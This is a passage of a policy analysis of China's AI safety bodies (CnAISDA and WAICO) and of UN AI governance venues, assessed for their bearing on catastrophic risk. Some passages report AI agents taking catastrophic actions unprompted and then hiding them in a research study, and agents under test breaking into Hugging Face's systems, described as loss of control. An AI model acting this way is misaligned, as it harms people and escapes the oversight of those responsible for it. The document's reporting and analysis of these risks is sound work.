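| Advising government | Yes, from inside government | Part of its role, but the channel is unclear | Several experts advise officials personally |
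| Representing the country abroad | Yes | Its main job | Some also work with foreign partners directly |

The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own in 2025, so it could hardly have tested frontier models itself.

Its structure is less unusual, since Canada, France and India also gave the job to a group of existing organizations instead of creating a new agency. CnAISDA's founders talk about catastrophic risk, and in that respect it is closer to the original British model than some of these institutes are. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither country mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control.

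The American institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, has weaknesses too. It can't stop a company from releasing a model, and companies take part in its tests voluntarily. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its test results. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, the source of these details, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who understand the models are not the ones with power. Still, five leading American developers have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models, and CnAISDA has no known agreement of this kind.

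### Who built it

Singer and his co-authors based their account of CnAISDA's origins on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. Elmgren and Guest had also written a paper on possible Chinese counterparts to the AISIs in October 2024, before the launch. Interviews were probably the best way to learn about negotiations that left little public record. But people who help build an institution may exaggerate their own part in it, and readers can't check what they said in private.

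The study gives most of the credit to a few "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea until officials take it up. Andrew Yao brought scientific prestige and had received a public letter of praise from Xi. At the 2024 Shanghai conference he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the body behind a 2021 set of ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control. Fu Ying had diplomatic experience, and Yi Zeng had briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks.

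According to the study, these experts became interested in founding an institute after Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when Max Tegmark raised the subject. Months of rumours and competition followed, as groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up rival bodies and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese AISI. In September 2024, Yi Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

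CnAISDA finally appeared at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Its hosts were Xue's institute at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao leads. Both are part of the network, along with:

- Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), both state-backed laboratories
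- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which both sit under the industry ministry.

Unlike the other organizations involved, CCID has little to do with AI safety. It coordinates more than twenty industry bodies, including the semiconductor association, and does some work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support or represent the industry among the safety experts.

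A network spared the government from choosing between the rival groups, which Singer and colleagues present as a practical advantage. A writer for Geopolitechs who attended side events in Paris took the same structure as a sign that Chinese research institutions lacked unified leadership on safety and that the government hadn't made up its mind. The groups' rivalry in 2024 is consistent with both explanations.

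At the launch, the organizers handed out a document with six proposals. The one most relevant to catastrophic risk is for scientists and governments to agree on red lines, and on thresholds that would give early warning of AI systems posing "catastrophic or existential risks". The Chinese version mentions the same risks, so the organizers didn't add this language only for foreigners. But the Chinese version calls for early warnings without mentioning thresholds, which are more demanding because someone has to decide in advance what level of danger is unacceptable.

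The document also says the world should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. This is difficult with open-weight models, and many of their leading developers are Chinese. In an article about the launch, Fu conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, arguing that their openness makes problems easier to find.

### Its two names and its ties to the state

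The association's Chinese name means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety first and replaces "network" with "association". Singer and colleagues think the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. That seems likely, though "development and safety" is also a stock pairing in Chinese policy, so the founders may have used the normal phrase in Chinese and adapted it in English for the Paris summit. They may have chosen "association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Fu used "Network" in her English article.

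CnAISDA is more accurately described as a network. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its website was still available only in English in October 2025, so the association presumably did not intend to supervise Chinese companies.

Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support but didn't say which part of the government it came from. Singer and colleagues guessed that it came from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency. They were probably right, since Huo Fupeng, who heads the commission's centre for innovation, confirmed the government's support in July 2025. But his confirmation only shows that the government approves of CnAISDA. It doesn't give the association power over companies, and the commission itself is not mainly a regulator.

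### From puzzlement to "significant victory" and back

The first Western account, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), was tentative. It appeared on 6 February, a few days before the launch. The association's website had broken links and named ten experts without saying what they did. DigiChina couldn't tell whether anyone was in charge, or who. A second website, first archived in September 2024, used the same Chinese name with a different English translation. DigiChina concluded that China wanted "a seat at the international AI safety table".

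The Geopolitechs writer was blunter after Paris, calling CnAISDA "a loose network without a secretariat or executive body". The writer argued that a list of famous institutions wouldn't amount to much without an agenda, authority or money. The writer also reported that the Chinese delegation saw the network of foreign AISIs as a way to set testing rules without China. That gave Beijing a reason to want its own institute even if its leaders did not fear catastrophic AI.

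In June, Singer and colleagues called CnAISDA a "significant victory" for the people in China who had long warned of catastrophic risks. They saw it as evidence that ideas about AI safety could spread between political systems without a treaty, and MIRI later cited the study in its memo of hopeful signs. But the victory was over who gets to speak for China, and the study found that CnAISDA had not yet led to substantial safety policies at home. Singer and colleagues also shared the suspicion that the government mainly wanted to take part in international meetings.

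The three researchers were less positive in October 2025, when they described CnAISDA in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". Many observers had expected the oversight system promised at the 2024 third plenum to become a Chinese AISI that tested models. The researchers also reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul safety commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

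A year later, Paul Triolo argued that foreigners had been asking the wrong question. In his contribution to the Asia Society report by Graylin and colleagues on the 2026 Shanghai conference, he wrote that China was spreading the work of an AISI across many organizations, as it often does with strategic technologies. He said that Shanghai builds the testing tools, while Beijing works out which risks to test for. On this view, CnAISDA is one part of the system, so its lack of staff matters less.

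### What a representative is good for

The sceptics are right that CnAISDA exists chiefly to represent China, and even its most sympathetic Western observers agree. It started abroad, published in English and had no staff to do anything else.

Singer and colleagues write that a clear "docking point" for coordination with foreign institutes could be useful even if CnAISDA adds no new capacity. In late 2024, a foreign official who wanted to discuss test methods would have found several Chinese bodies with similar names and no way to tell which one the government backed. CnAISDA also gave China a way to discuss frontier risks outside the United Nations, the forum it usually prefers.

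Foreigners could already work with CnAISDA's members before it was founded. Singapore had tested AI models for weaknesses with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and Britain's institute had contacted Chinese organizations. CnAISDA adds official approval, which may make Chinese researchers more comfortable about meeting foreigners.

American policy has made the association harder to use as a point of contact. In March 2025, a month after the launch, the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers. The listing doesn't ban conversation, but it is unclear how much technical discussion is allowed, and a cautious American lawyer might advise against contact.

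A bigger problem is that CnAISDA can't promise much. The Shanghai AI Lab, probably its most capable member, trains large models itself, so its staff know how to examine other developers' models. Its OpenCompass system runs hundreds of tests, and for its 2025 study of extreme risks it used Inspect, software made by the British institute. Using the same software makes results easier to compare, a practical form of cooperation that needed no treaty. Yet Triolo found little public evidence that the lab can demand access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that a bad result would affect the regulators' decision. The lab also competes with some of the companies whose models it might judge.

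Triolo's argument therefore holds for scientific exchange. CnAISDA can introduce a British researcher to good Chinese experts who can explain how they test for deception. But neither CnAISDA nor its members could assure the British government that a dangerous Chinese model would not be released.

### The record since Paris

CnAISDA's first big event after the launch was a three-hour session at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, where Yu Xiaohui gave his warning about weapons. Hinton, Bengio and Yao took part. Concordia AI noted that none of the conference's main sessions had been explicitly about safety before. The total number of forums on safety and governance rose only from 15 in 2024 to 16, so CnAISDA mostly made the subject more prominent on the programme.

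The session's main result was a new version of the voluntary commitments CAICT had announced in December 2024. Companies now promised to assess more thoroughly how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. They also promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields", but the new version didn't define these risks and dropped the earlier references to AI agents and robots. The only entirely new commitment was to take part in international dialogue on safety, which somewhat supports the view that CnAISDA is for foreign relations.

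It is unclear which companies signed. CAICT's list of 22 companies includes DeepSeek, but AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. Both could be right if the list included everyone who had signed either version.

At the next conference, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that more than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated testing and named misuse, loss of control during long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" (presumably the weakening of people's own thinking) as the three main dangers. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Lab described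 a way to grade how mature an organization's safety work is. Participants also discussed how countries might recognize each other's safety standards.

The meeting was more technical than a diplomatic reception, and a closed meeting may allow franker discussion than a public one. But in its account, the institute doesn't mention any joint test, shared data or agreement with a foreign AISI, or say whether any of the visitors worked for one.

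The members' own research is more impressive. In March 2025, Concordia AI described a study by researchers from Yao's institutions and others, with Xu Wei of Tsinghua among the senior authors. They ran 14,400 trials of AI agents, based on 12 leading language models, in simulated crises such as wars and pandemics. Many models took catastrophic actions unprompted, then tried to hide what they had done. Models with stronger reasoning were often more dangerous. A Western AISI might well have run a study like this. It is good evidence that China has suitable experts, but they could have done the work without CnAISDA.

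### Whether China has met Carnegie's tests

Singer and colleagues proposed using the July 2025 conference in Shanghai as an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China, based on how seriously top leaders treated frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. The harder test was whether CnAISDA's experts could change domestic policy, especially on rigorous testing of Chinese frontier models. In October the three researchers said China had to move from talking about the risks to reducing them.

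The July 2025 conference produced weak results. Concordia AI found Li Qiang's main messages very similar to the previous year's. The ministers' meeting was mostly about the gap between rich and poor countries, and the companies' new promises were voluntary and vague. Xi's remarks on loss of control in July 2026 were much closer to what the researchers had wanted from top leaders, but they came a year late.

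Domestic policy has moved further since then, notably with CAICT's expanded benchmark and the TC260 framework of September 2026. AI Safety in China also reported that a national standards body had set up a working group on AI safety. Some of the new testing, though, concerns problems other than catastrophe. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark that deals with problems such as data leaks and false answers.

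On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the planning agency said China was speeding up work on AI legislation and would set safety standards for every stage of a model's life. Developers would have to manage risks better and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities, according to *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Wang also promised transition periods and "sandboxes", where companies can experiment under looser rules. These are plans, and the report doesn't mention compulsory tests for catastrophic risks.

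Companies have changed less, judging by the low disclosure rate that China Economic Review reported, but there are some newer signs of caution. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI covered a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance.

It is also hard to credit CnAISDA with the policy changes. Singer and colleagues thought its experts might have influenced Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025, when he called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. But the government had already listed AI safety among the risks to monitor in a revised national emergency plan, published two weeks after CnAISDA's launch in Paris. Officials must have drafted most of that plan before the launch. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo that April, came from Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not one of CnAISDA's founding members. Yao,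 Xue and Fu may well have influenced policy, but they had access to officials long before CnAISDA existed.

On the evidence so far, China has partly met the criterion about its leaders but not the one about rigorous testing. Its experts can and sometimes do test frontier models for catastrophic risks, but no known rule requires developers to submit to such tests before release or act on the results. The planned AI law could create that requirement. If it does, the internet regulator would be a more natural enforcer than CnAISDA, because the regulator already oversees the safety assessments that Chinese chatbots must pass.

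## Whether the World AI Cooperation Organization could reduce catastrophic risk

CnAISDA gives foreign researchers a point of contact in China, while WAICO is for governments. WAICO is the closest yet to the international AI institution that Beijing said in 2023 it would support. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of that year's Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Initiative also called for AI to stay under human control, but WAICO's first tasks do not address this.

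### What the founding agreement sets up

The agreement creates a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, the Council can set up working groups and subsidiary bodies, and can grant observer status to intergovernmental organizations and non-member states. Companies, universities and campaign groups aren't listed as eligible. Britain's AI Security Institute could presumably send someone as part of a government delegation, but Concordia AI or MIRI would have to rely on events around the meetings.

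The agreement lists four purposes, the last of which is addressing AI risks. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), RCC, a body that links the communications authorities of former Soviet states, lists the new organization's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source development. Neither RCC nor SESEC mentions any duty to test models, report accidents or admit inspectors.

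Three days after the signing, Xinhua reported three priorities for the organization, none of which is safety. The first is to build up AI skills and access in developing countries through training, joint research and technical cooperation. The second is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to encourage them to build open-source projects together. The third is to support the UN and its development goals. Xinhua also assured governments that joining would not place "unnecessary" limits on their AI development.

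That assurance probably appeals to countries that fear having to follow rules set by others. But a body meant to prevent catastrophes would have to limit at least the developers of the most powerful models, and Xinhua didn't explain who would decide which limits were necessary.

Nobody has said publicly how much money WAICO will have. SESEC wrote after the July signings that WAICO's leadership was still unsettled, and didn't explain how the Council votes. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November in a published decision that is one sentence long and contains no reservations.

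The organization has more formal structure than it did before the signing. A June draft of *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 14 other AI governance bodies and agreements, scoring each out of five based on whether it had a published charter, a secretariat, its own budget, a decision-making process and clear membership. WAICO scored one. The signed agreement provides for all of these except, as far as has been reported, a budget. WAICO might now score four by the same method, although its Secretariat isn't fully working yet.

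### Who has joined

The London think tank Chatham House, in *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), and the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), in the introduction to its collection *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), both described all 29 founders as countries of the Global South. This is a loose term for developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The description is wrong for at least Russia, which Chatham House gave as an example, Belarus and Serbia. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 pointed out in the CEIAS collection that Serbia's membership gives the organization a foothold in Europe.

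Western governments can share AI test methods with Kenya or Indonesia fairly easily, but sharing them with WAICO as a whole would mean sharing them with Russia, and also with Iran, which signed two weeks after the founders. This matters for safety work because a test of whether a model can hack into a power station, for example, contains information useful to someone planning to do it.

SESEC repeats a Chinese centre's estimate that the first 37 members cover nearly half the world's territory and population. Their share of the population is closer to two-fifths, or about 3.3 billion people. Population is also a poor guide to where the dangerous models are. China is the only member whose companies build models near the frontier, and none of the 37 belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Some of the other members could still matter. Malaysia, for example, hosts many data centres,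 so any scheme to monitor advanced chips would need its help.

Guey and colleagues consider WAICO's combination of open membership and a focus on development its most distinctive feature. Several Western-led bodies require members to share democratic values, but WAICO has "no values or regime-type test for entry". Open membership is the better rule for reducing catastrophic risk, because a test of democratic values would keep out China, one of the two countries whose participation matters most. The other, the United States, could join WAICO under its rules but hasn't.

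### What a body for catastrophic risk would need

Lewis Ho, Yoshua Bengio and nine other researchers described four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). A commission would bring experts together to agree on what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. A governance organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A third body would give more countries access to advanced AI, and a fourth would run a large international project on safety research. The researchers treated these as separate models because their functions can conflict and require different members.

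Judging by the debates about China, governments would also need a way to warn each other about an escaped model or an AI-run cyberattack, and the countries that develop the most powerful models would have to take part.

| What is needed | What WAICO offers so far |
|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | Joint research, mainly to build capacity; no announced panel on risk |
| Safety standards | A mandate to harmonize technical standards; no announced standard for frontier models |
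| Inspection or verification | Nothing announced |
| Emergency communication | Nothing announced |
| Joint safety research | A stated aim of promoting trustworthy AI, but no announced project |
| Wider access to AI | Its first priority |
| Main developer states | China, but not the United States |

WAICO is therefore closest to Ho and colleagues' third model, which is about access, as might be expected of a body made up mostly of countries without frontier developers. Graylin and colleagues report that when the UN asked for views before its own AI dialogue in July, governments put capacity building first, while most non-government groups put safety first.

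The lack of a scientific panel is the least serious gap, since the UN already has one. The lack of inspections is much more serious, at least for anyone who wants a halt or an enforceable limit. WAICO also covers only civilian AI. That wouldn't rule out inspections, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. But an army can use a copy of a civilian AI model while the original stays in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

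Wider access could also increase the danger. An open-weight model shared with a country for its hospitals may also be able to help with cyberattacks or making pathogens, and anyone can download it. Ho and colleagues saw the spread of dangerous abilities as a problem for any body that promotes access. China has an economic reason to spread its models this way. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, wrote for CEIAS that Beijing wants open-weight systems to become "the global default", though giving them away makes it hard for their developers to charge much. Developers that earn little may spend less on testing.

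Offering access to technology can help a safety regime when the access comes with conditions. The nuclear system offered countries help with civilian technology, and most accepted inspections in return. The IAEA opened in 1957 largely to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and its inspections became comprehensive for most members only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. WAICO might develop similarly, starting with training and models and then asking members to meet safety standards in exchange. However, the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the IAEA from the start, and Beijing has attached no safety conditions to what WAICO offers.

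Jianyun Huang, a law researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, proposed a much stronger organization than the one in the agreement governments had signed eight days earlier. Huang's *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) describes a WAICO with binding safety standards, an incident-reporting system and a facility for evaluating frontier models. States would first agree on a general treaty, then add more demanding protocols as they became willing to.

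One of Huang's examples would suit the real WAICO. Under the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, a country that departs from an international standard has to notify the others. Huang argues that this modest rule produced wide compliance because governments could see who was falling short. Under a similar rule for AI, members could report whether their developers test powerful models before release for the ability to help with biological weapons. The rule would respect national sovereignty, which China insists on, and the Council could assign a working group to draft it. But it would depend on governments telling the truth, so it could not support a halt.

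### Expectations in 2025 and verdicts in 2026

When Li Qiang proposed the organization, some people expected it to set rules as well as offer training. Outlook Business's *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described it as a counterweight to Western rule-making that would produce standards on "safety, ethics and interoperability". In a 2025 editorial, the science journal Nature urged other governments to join. But Guey and colleagues cite Nature among the sceptics who asked who would pay for it and how it could be open to everyone yet make effective rules.

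Concordia AI was more cautious. It thought the body could become a significant part of Chinese AI diplomacy, but that there were "too few public details to judge its impact". Vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu had invited other countries to help with the initial design, so some of the vagueness may have been deliberate. The signed agreement has since settled several of Concordia's questions about form, but it doesn't establish whether anyone will do safety work there, which is what a safety group would care about most.

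Frontier-risk organizations have said very little about WAICO. Concordia's remarks from July 2025, almost a year before the launch, are still the clearest public assessment from one of them. MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety don't appear to have published any assessment of it. They may have discussed it privately, or been busy with the summits between Trump and Xi. But these groups search Chinese policy for anything that might help prevent a disaster, so their silence suggests that they don't expect much from WAICO, though it could also mean that they haven't looked closely.

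Most of the published judgements therefore come from people with other interests. Chatham House saw the organization as part of a Chinese bid to set AI norms, helped by cheap and capable models such as Kimi K3. It also warned that when China refers to human control of AI, it effectively means control by Party bodies. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand the organization's membership greatly.

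Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's collection, expected WAICO to steer developing countries towards Chinese technology. She noted that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance organizations had mostly done poorly, but thought this offer was more attractive than most. She wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before she believed WAICO was gaining traction. Nine more countries have signed since the signing ceremony, but of the eight that SESEC names, only Georgia broadens the range much.

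Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, doubted that WAICO was mainly a rule-making body. On the evidence so far, she called it an "institutionalized container" for what China was already doing with individual countries. She expected Chinese norms to spread more through models and infrastructure than through documents. Her view seems closer to WAICO's stated priorities than Chatham House's reading, although WAICO's mandate to harmonize standards lends that reading some support.

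Blablová also argued that WAICO could make AI safer around the world if it encouraged stricter testing, as more people are using Chinese models. Studies have found that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into harmful behaviour than comparable Western ones.

WAICO's members have some power to press developers to publish safety test results because they are potential customers. A health ministry in Ethiopia or Brazil could refuse to use a model without published results, which Chinese developers now rarely provide. A group of ministries that all asked for the same tests would be harder to ignore. They would probably ask first about privacy, accuracy and local languages, though, since those issues affect their citizens every day. Testing would also have to happen before release, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

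### Joining, observing or staying out

Caster gives the best reason for staying out of WAICO. He argues that institutions gain influence by bringing governments together, training officials and setting technical standards, because these activities slowly determine what people accept as good practice. WAICO could do this without replacing any existing body. Its members could learn Chinese approaches in Shanghai and then promote them in places with more influence. Caster says these approaches include state control of information.

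This worry applies directly to AI safety because the Chinese word for safety also covers political control of content. A WAICO safety standard might combine a useful test of whether a model would help someone make nerve agents with a requirement that it block criticism of the government. A Western country that had helped write the test would find it hard to disown the censorship requirement.

But staying away doesn't prevent any of this. WAICO has 38 members without the West, and if Blablová is right, Chinese norms will spread with Chinese models whether or not British or Canadian officials attend. Censorship and catastrophic risk are also partly separate problems. A government that censors chatbots can still have good tests for biological weapons risks, and other countries would be safer if it used them. A government can most easily justify staying out if it thinks its presence would give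 WAICO a lot of prestige and its arguments would change very little.

Supporters of joining can point out that the organization is new and hasn't settled its detailed programme. The Council can create a working group on testing if its members agree. China's 2025 Action Plan already called for platforms where countries recognize each other's safety assessments, and WAICO would be an obvious place to run one. A member that proposed this would be asking Beijing to carry out its own plan. Xinhua also said membership doesn't affect a country's cooperation with others, so joining shouldn't prevent a government from working with Western institutes.

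Kenya may be the best placed to bring test methods from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to WAICO, or the other way, because it belongs to WAICO and was a founding member of the network. Kenya, Brazil and South Africa have already signed, so they could most usefully consider what to ask WAICO for.

A Western government would get a worse deal from joining. It would give the organization prestige immediately but gain influence only later, if at all. China supplies the headquarters and the most capable models, and will presumably supply much of the money, so it is likely to have more say than a new member with one seat. The other members mostly want access to AI, and Xinhua has assured them that WAICO won't impose unnecessary limits, so a proposal for strict safety rules might fail even if China supported it.

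In the Asia Society report, Alvin Graylin prefers a middle course between joining WAICO and boycotting it. He thinks people who see WAICO as a rival to the UN are right about China's intentions, but that its actual work on training and access fits well with the UN's plans. He suggests that outsiders become observers, take part in technical work on evaluation standards and connect WAICO's programmes to a proposed UN fund. Several people he met in Shanghai raised, without his asking, an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the IAEA, which he called the most concrete opening for multilateral work he came across.

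Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group also saw Xi's new emphasis on safety as an opening to explore in "various forums". She named the US–China dialogue as one of them but didn't mention WAICO.

Observing requires little of a government, and officials could use the meetings to discuss incident reports or testing with officials from countries they rarely meet with. But there may be nothing to observe, since WAICO has announced no safety meetings, and the annual Shanghai conference already brings the same people together. Graylin himself expected little support for proposals about loss of control. Observers would have even less influence than a new member, and the Council could refuse to admit them.

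For governments outside WAICO that care mainly about catastrophic risk, observing still looks like the best of the three choices, because it doesn't require them to endorse the organization and they can leave if nothing happens. They could safely discuss general methods for reporting incidents with 38 governments, but would have to keep detailed tests for hacking or biological weapons within smaller groups open to China and closed to Russia and Iran.

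## How UN bodies compare as a venue for frontier risk

China set up WAICO, but it says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. The UN suits Beijing because every country has one vote in the General Assembly and most members are developing countries. Ma Zhaoxu told a UN meeting that AI governance "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations" (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). Lim wrote that Beijing wants an equal say in setting AI standards (*China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, 2026).

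Anyone who wants China in an agreement on catastrophic risk therefore has to consider what the UN can do about that risk. In a resolution of 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a forum for governments to discuss it.

### What each body may say

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has 40 members, who don't represent their governments. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair it. Two members are from China, two from the United States, and one each from Russia and Iran. The Chinese members, Haitao Song and Jian Wang, are not among the scientists Western safety groups know best, such as Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng.

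The Panel's reports have to be "non-prescriptive", so they may describe catastrophic risks but not tell governments what to do about them. They also cover only non-military AI, which leaves out the control of nuclear weapons. But the Panel has unusual freedom because the UN doesn't review or approve its findings, whereas governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line.

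The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, though companies, researchers and campaign groups also take part. Its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss cooperation and share lessons so that AI serves the UN's development goals and helps close digital divides. A government can still raise loss of control there. One of the four themes on the Geneva agenda was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", and another included human oversight.

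### What they produced in 2026

The Panel wrote its preliminary report in three months and released it on 1 July. The report warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The two main reasons it gives are that AI may give novices advanced skills in fields such as hacking and biotechnology, and that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It also says that developers of open-weight models, which include many leading Chinese models, have "almost none" of the ability to limit misuse that developers of closed models have.

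Brookings reported that the co-chairs deliberately made no recommendations, to avoid politicizing the evidence. Their report still comes close to making one when it says that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting should ensure that society doesn't build and deploy systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm".

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Brookings reported that the United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty.

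Secretary-General Guterres named safety first among his four priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). But the discussion of safety in Geneva had a different emphasis from Bengio's. Guterres wanted any future agreement to protect children above all from manipulation and abuse, as Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported.

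The diplomats who chaired the meeting, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

- AI's promise for development, if countries build the capacity to use it
- the divides between countries in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, especially the protection of children
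- the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a place to convene it.

None of these is about catastrophic risk.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI instead moved toward frontier risk. It had planned briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work, but its first brief, on 21 September, was about a breach that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio as saying that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

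The Panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a term the UN normally uses for war and peace.

### What frontier-risk analysts made of them

Researchers at Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment considered a scientific panel on AI before the UN had one. In August 2024, Carnegie warned that AI would be a harder subject for such a panel than climate change, because its effects are more difficult to measure and more closely tied to national rivalry.

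The following May, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a design for the panel in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, drawing on nuclear, aviation and climate institutions. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, which Robert Trager directs, published a version as *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025). In that version, a committee of experts would write an annual report in time for each Dialogue, and working groups could issue extra reports on urgent topics. A separate advisory council would review the annual report and could add footnotes. The researchers thought this arrangement would balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

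The real Panel has the annual report and the extra briefs but no such council. Not having one probably helped it publish on the Hugging Face breach within about two months. But no government has had to endorse the findings, so Beijing and Washington can praise the science without acting on it.

Other specialists were more hopeful about the UN's reach than its power. Value the Markets' *AI's double-edged sword* quotes Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, who called the two bodies "a symbolic triumph" when they began but expected them to be "mostly powerless". At a private Brookings discussion in July 2026, several experts thought the Panel's report had taken the UN's work beyond capacity building into safety and security. Others found the Geneva talks abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific,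 such as responding to incidents with open-weight models.

Some participants also said that categories from the international safety reports, such as misuse and malfunction, now appear in Chinese AI law. If so, a scientific assessment can influence Chinese policy without a treaty. That is encouraging for the Panel, though borrowed categories don't show that China has adopted strict rules. There is also little reason to credit the Panel with Xi's remarks on loss of control. They came 16 days after its report, but Xi had already raised the subject with the Politburo in January.

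### The Call for AI Red Lines

Many safety advocates wanted the UN to do more than study the problem. They launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered in New York. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organizers came from the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Dan Hendrycks, Trager and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

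The Panel's future co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, also signed. They are therefore on record as wanting binding limits, but they lead a body that is not allowed to recommend any.

The campaign doesn't endorse particular red lines. Its examples are much broader than the five red lines that IDAIS agreed on in Beijing in 2024, and include autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, sexual images of children and chatbots that pretend to be human, as well as AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. A longer list attracts more supporters, but it also means that a campaign led by safety groups mixed catastrophic risk with other problems before any diplomat had worked on the text.

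The Call's Chinese signatories include the experts Yao, Yi Zeng, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, as well as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). No leading American developer signed as a company. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported the Call the next day, and even mentioned mass surveillance and social scoring among the uses that governments might ban.

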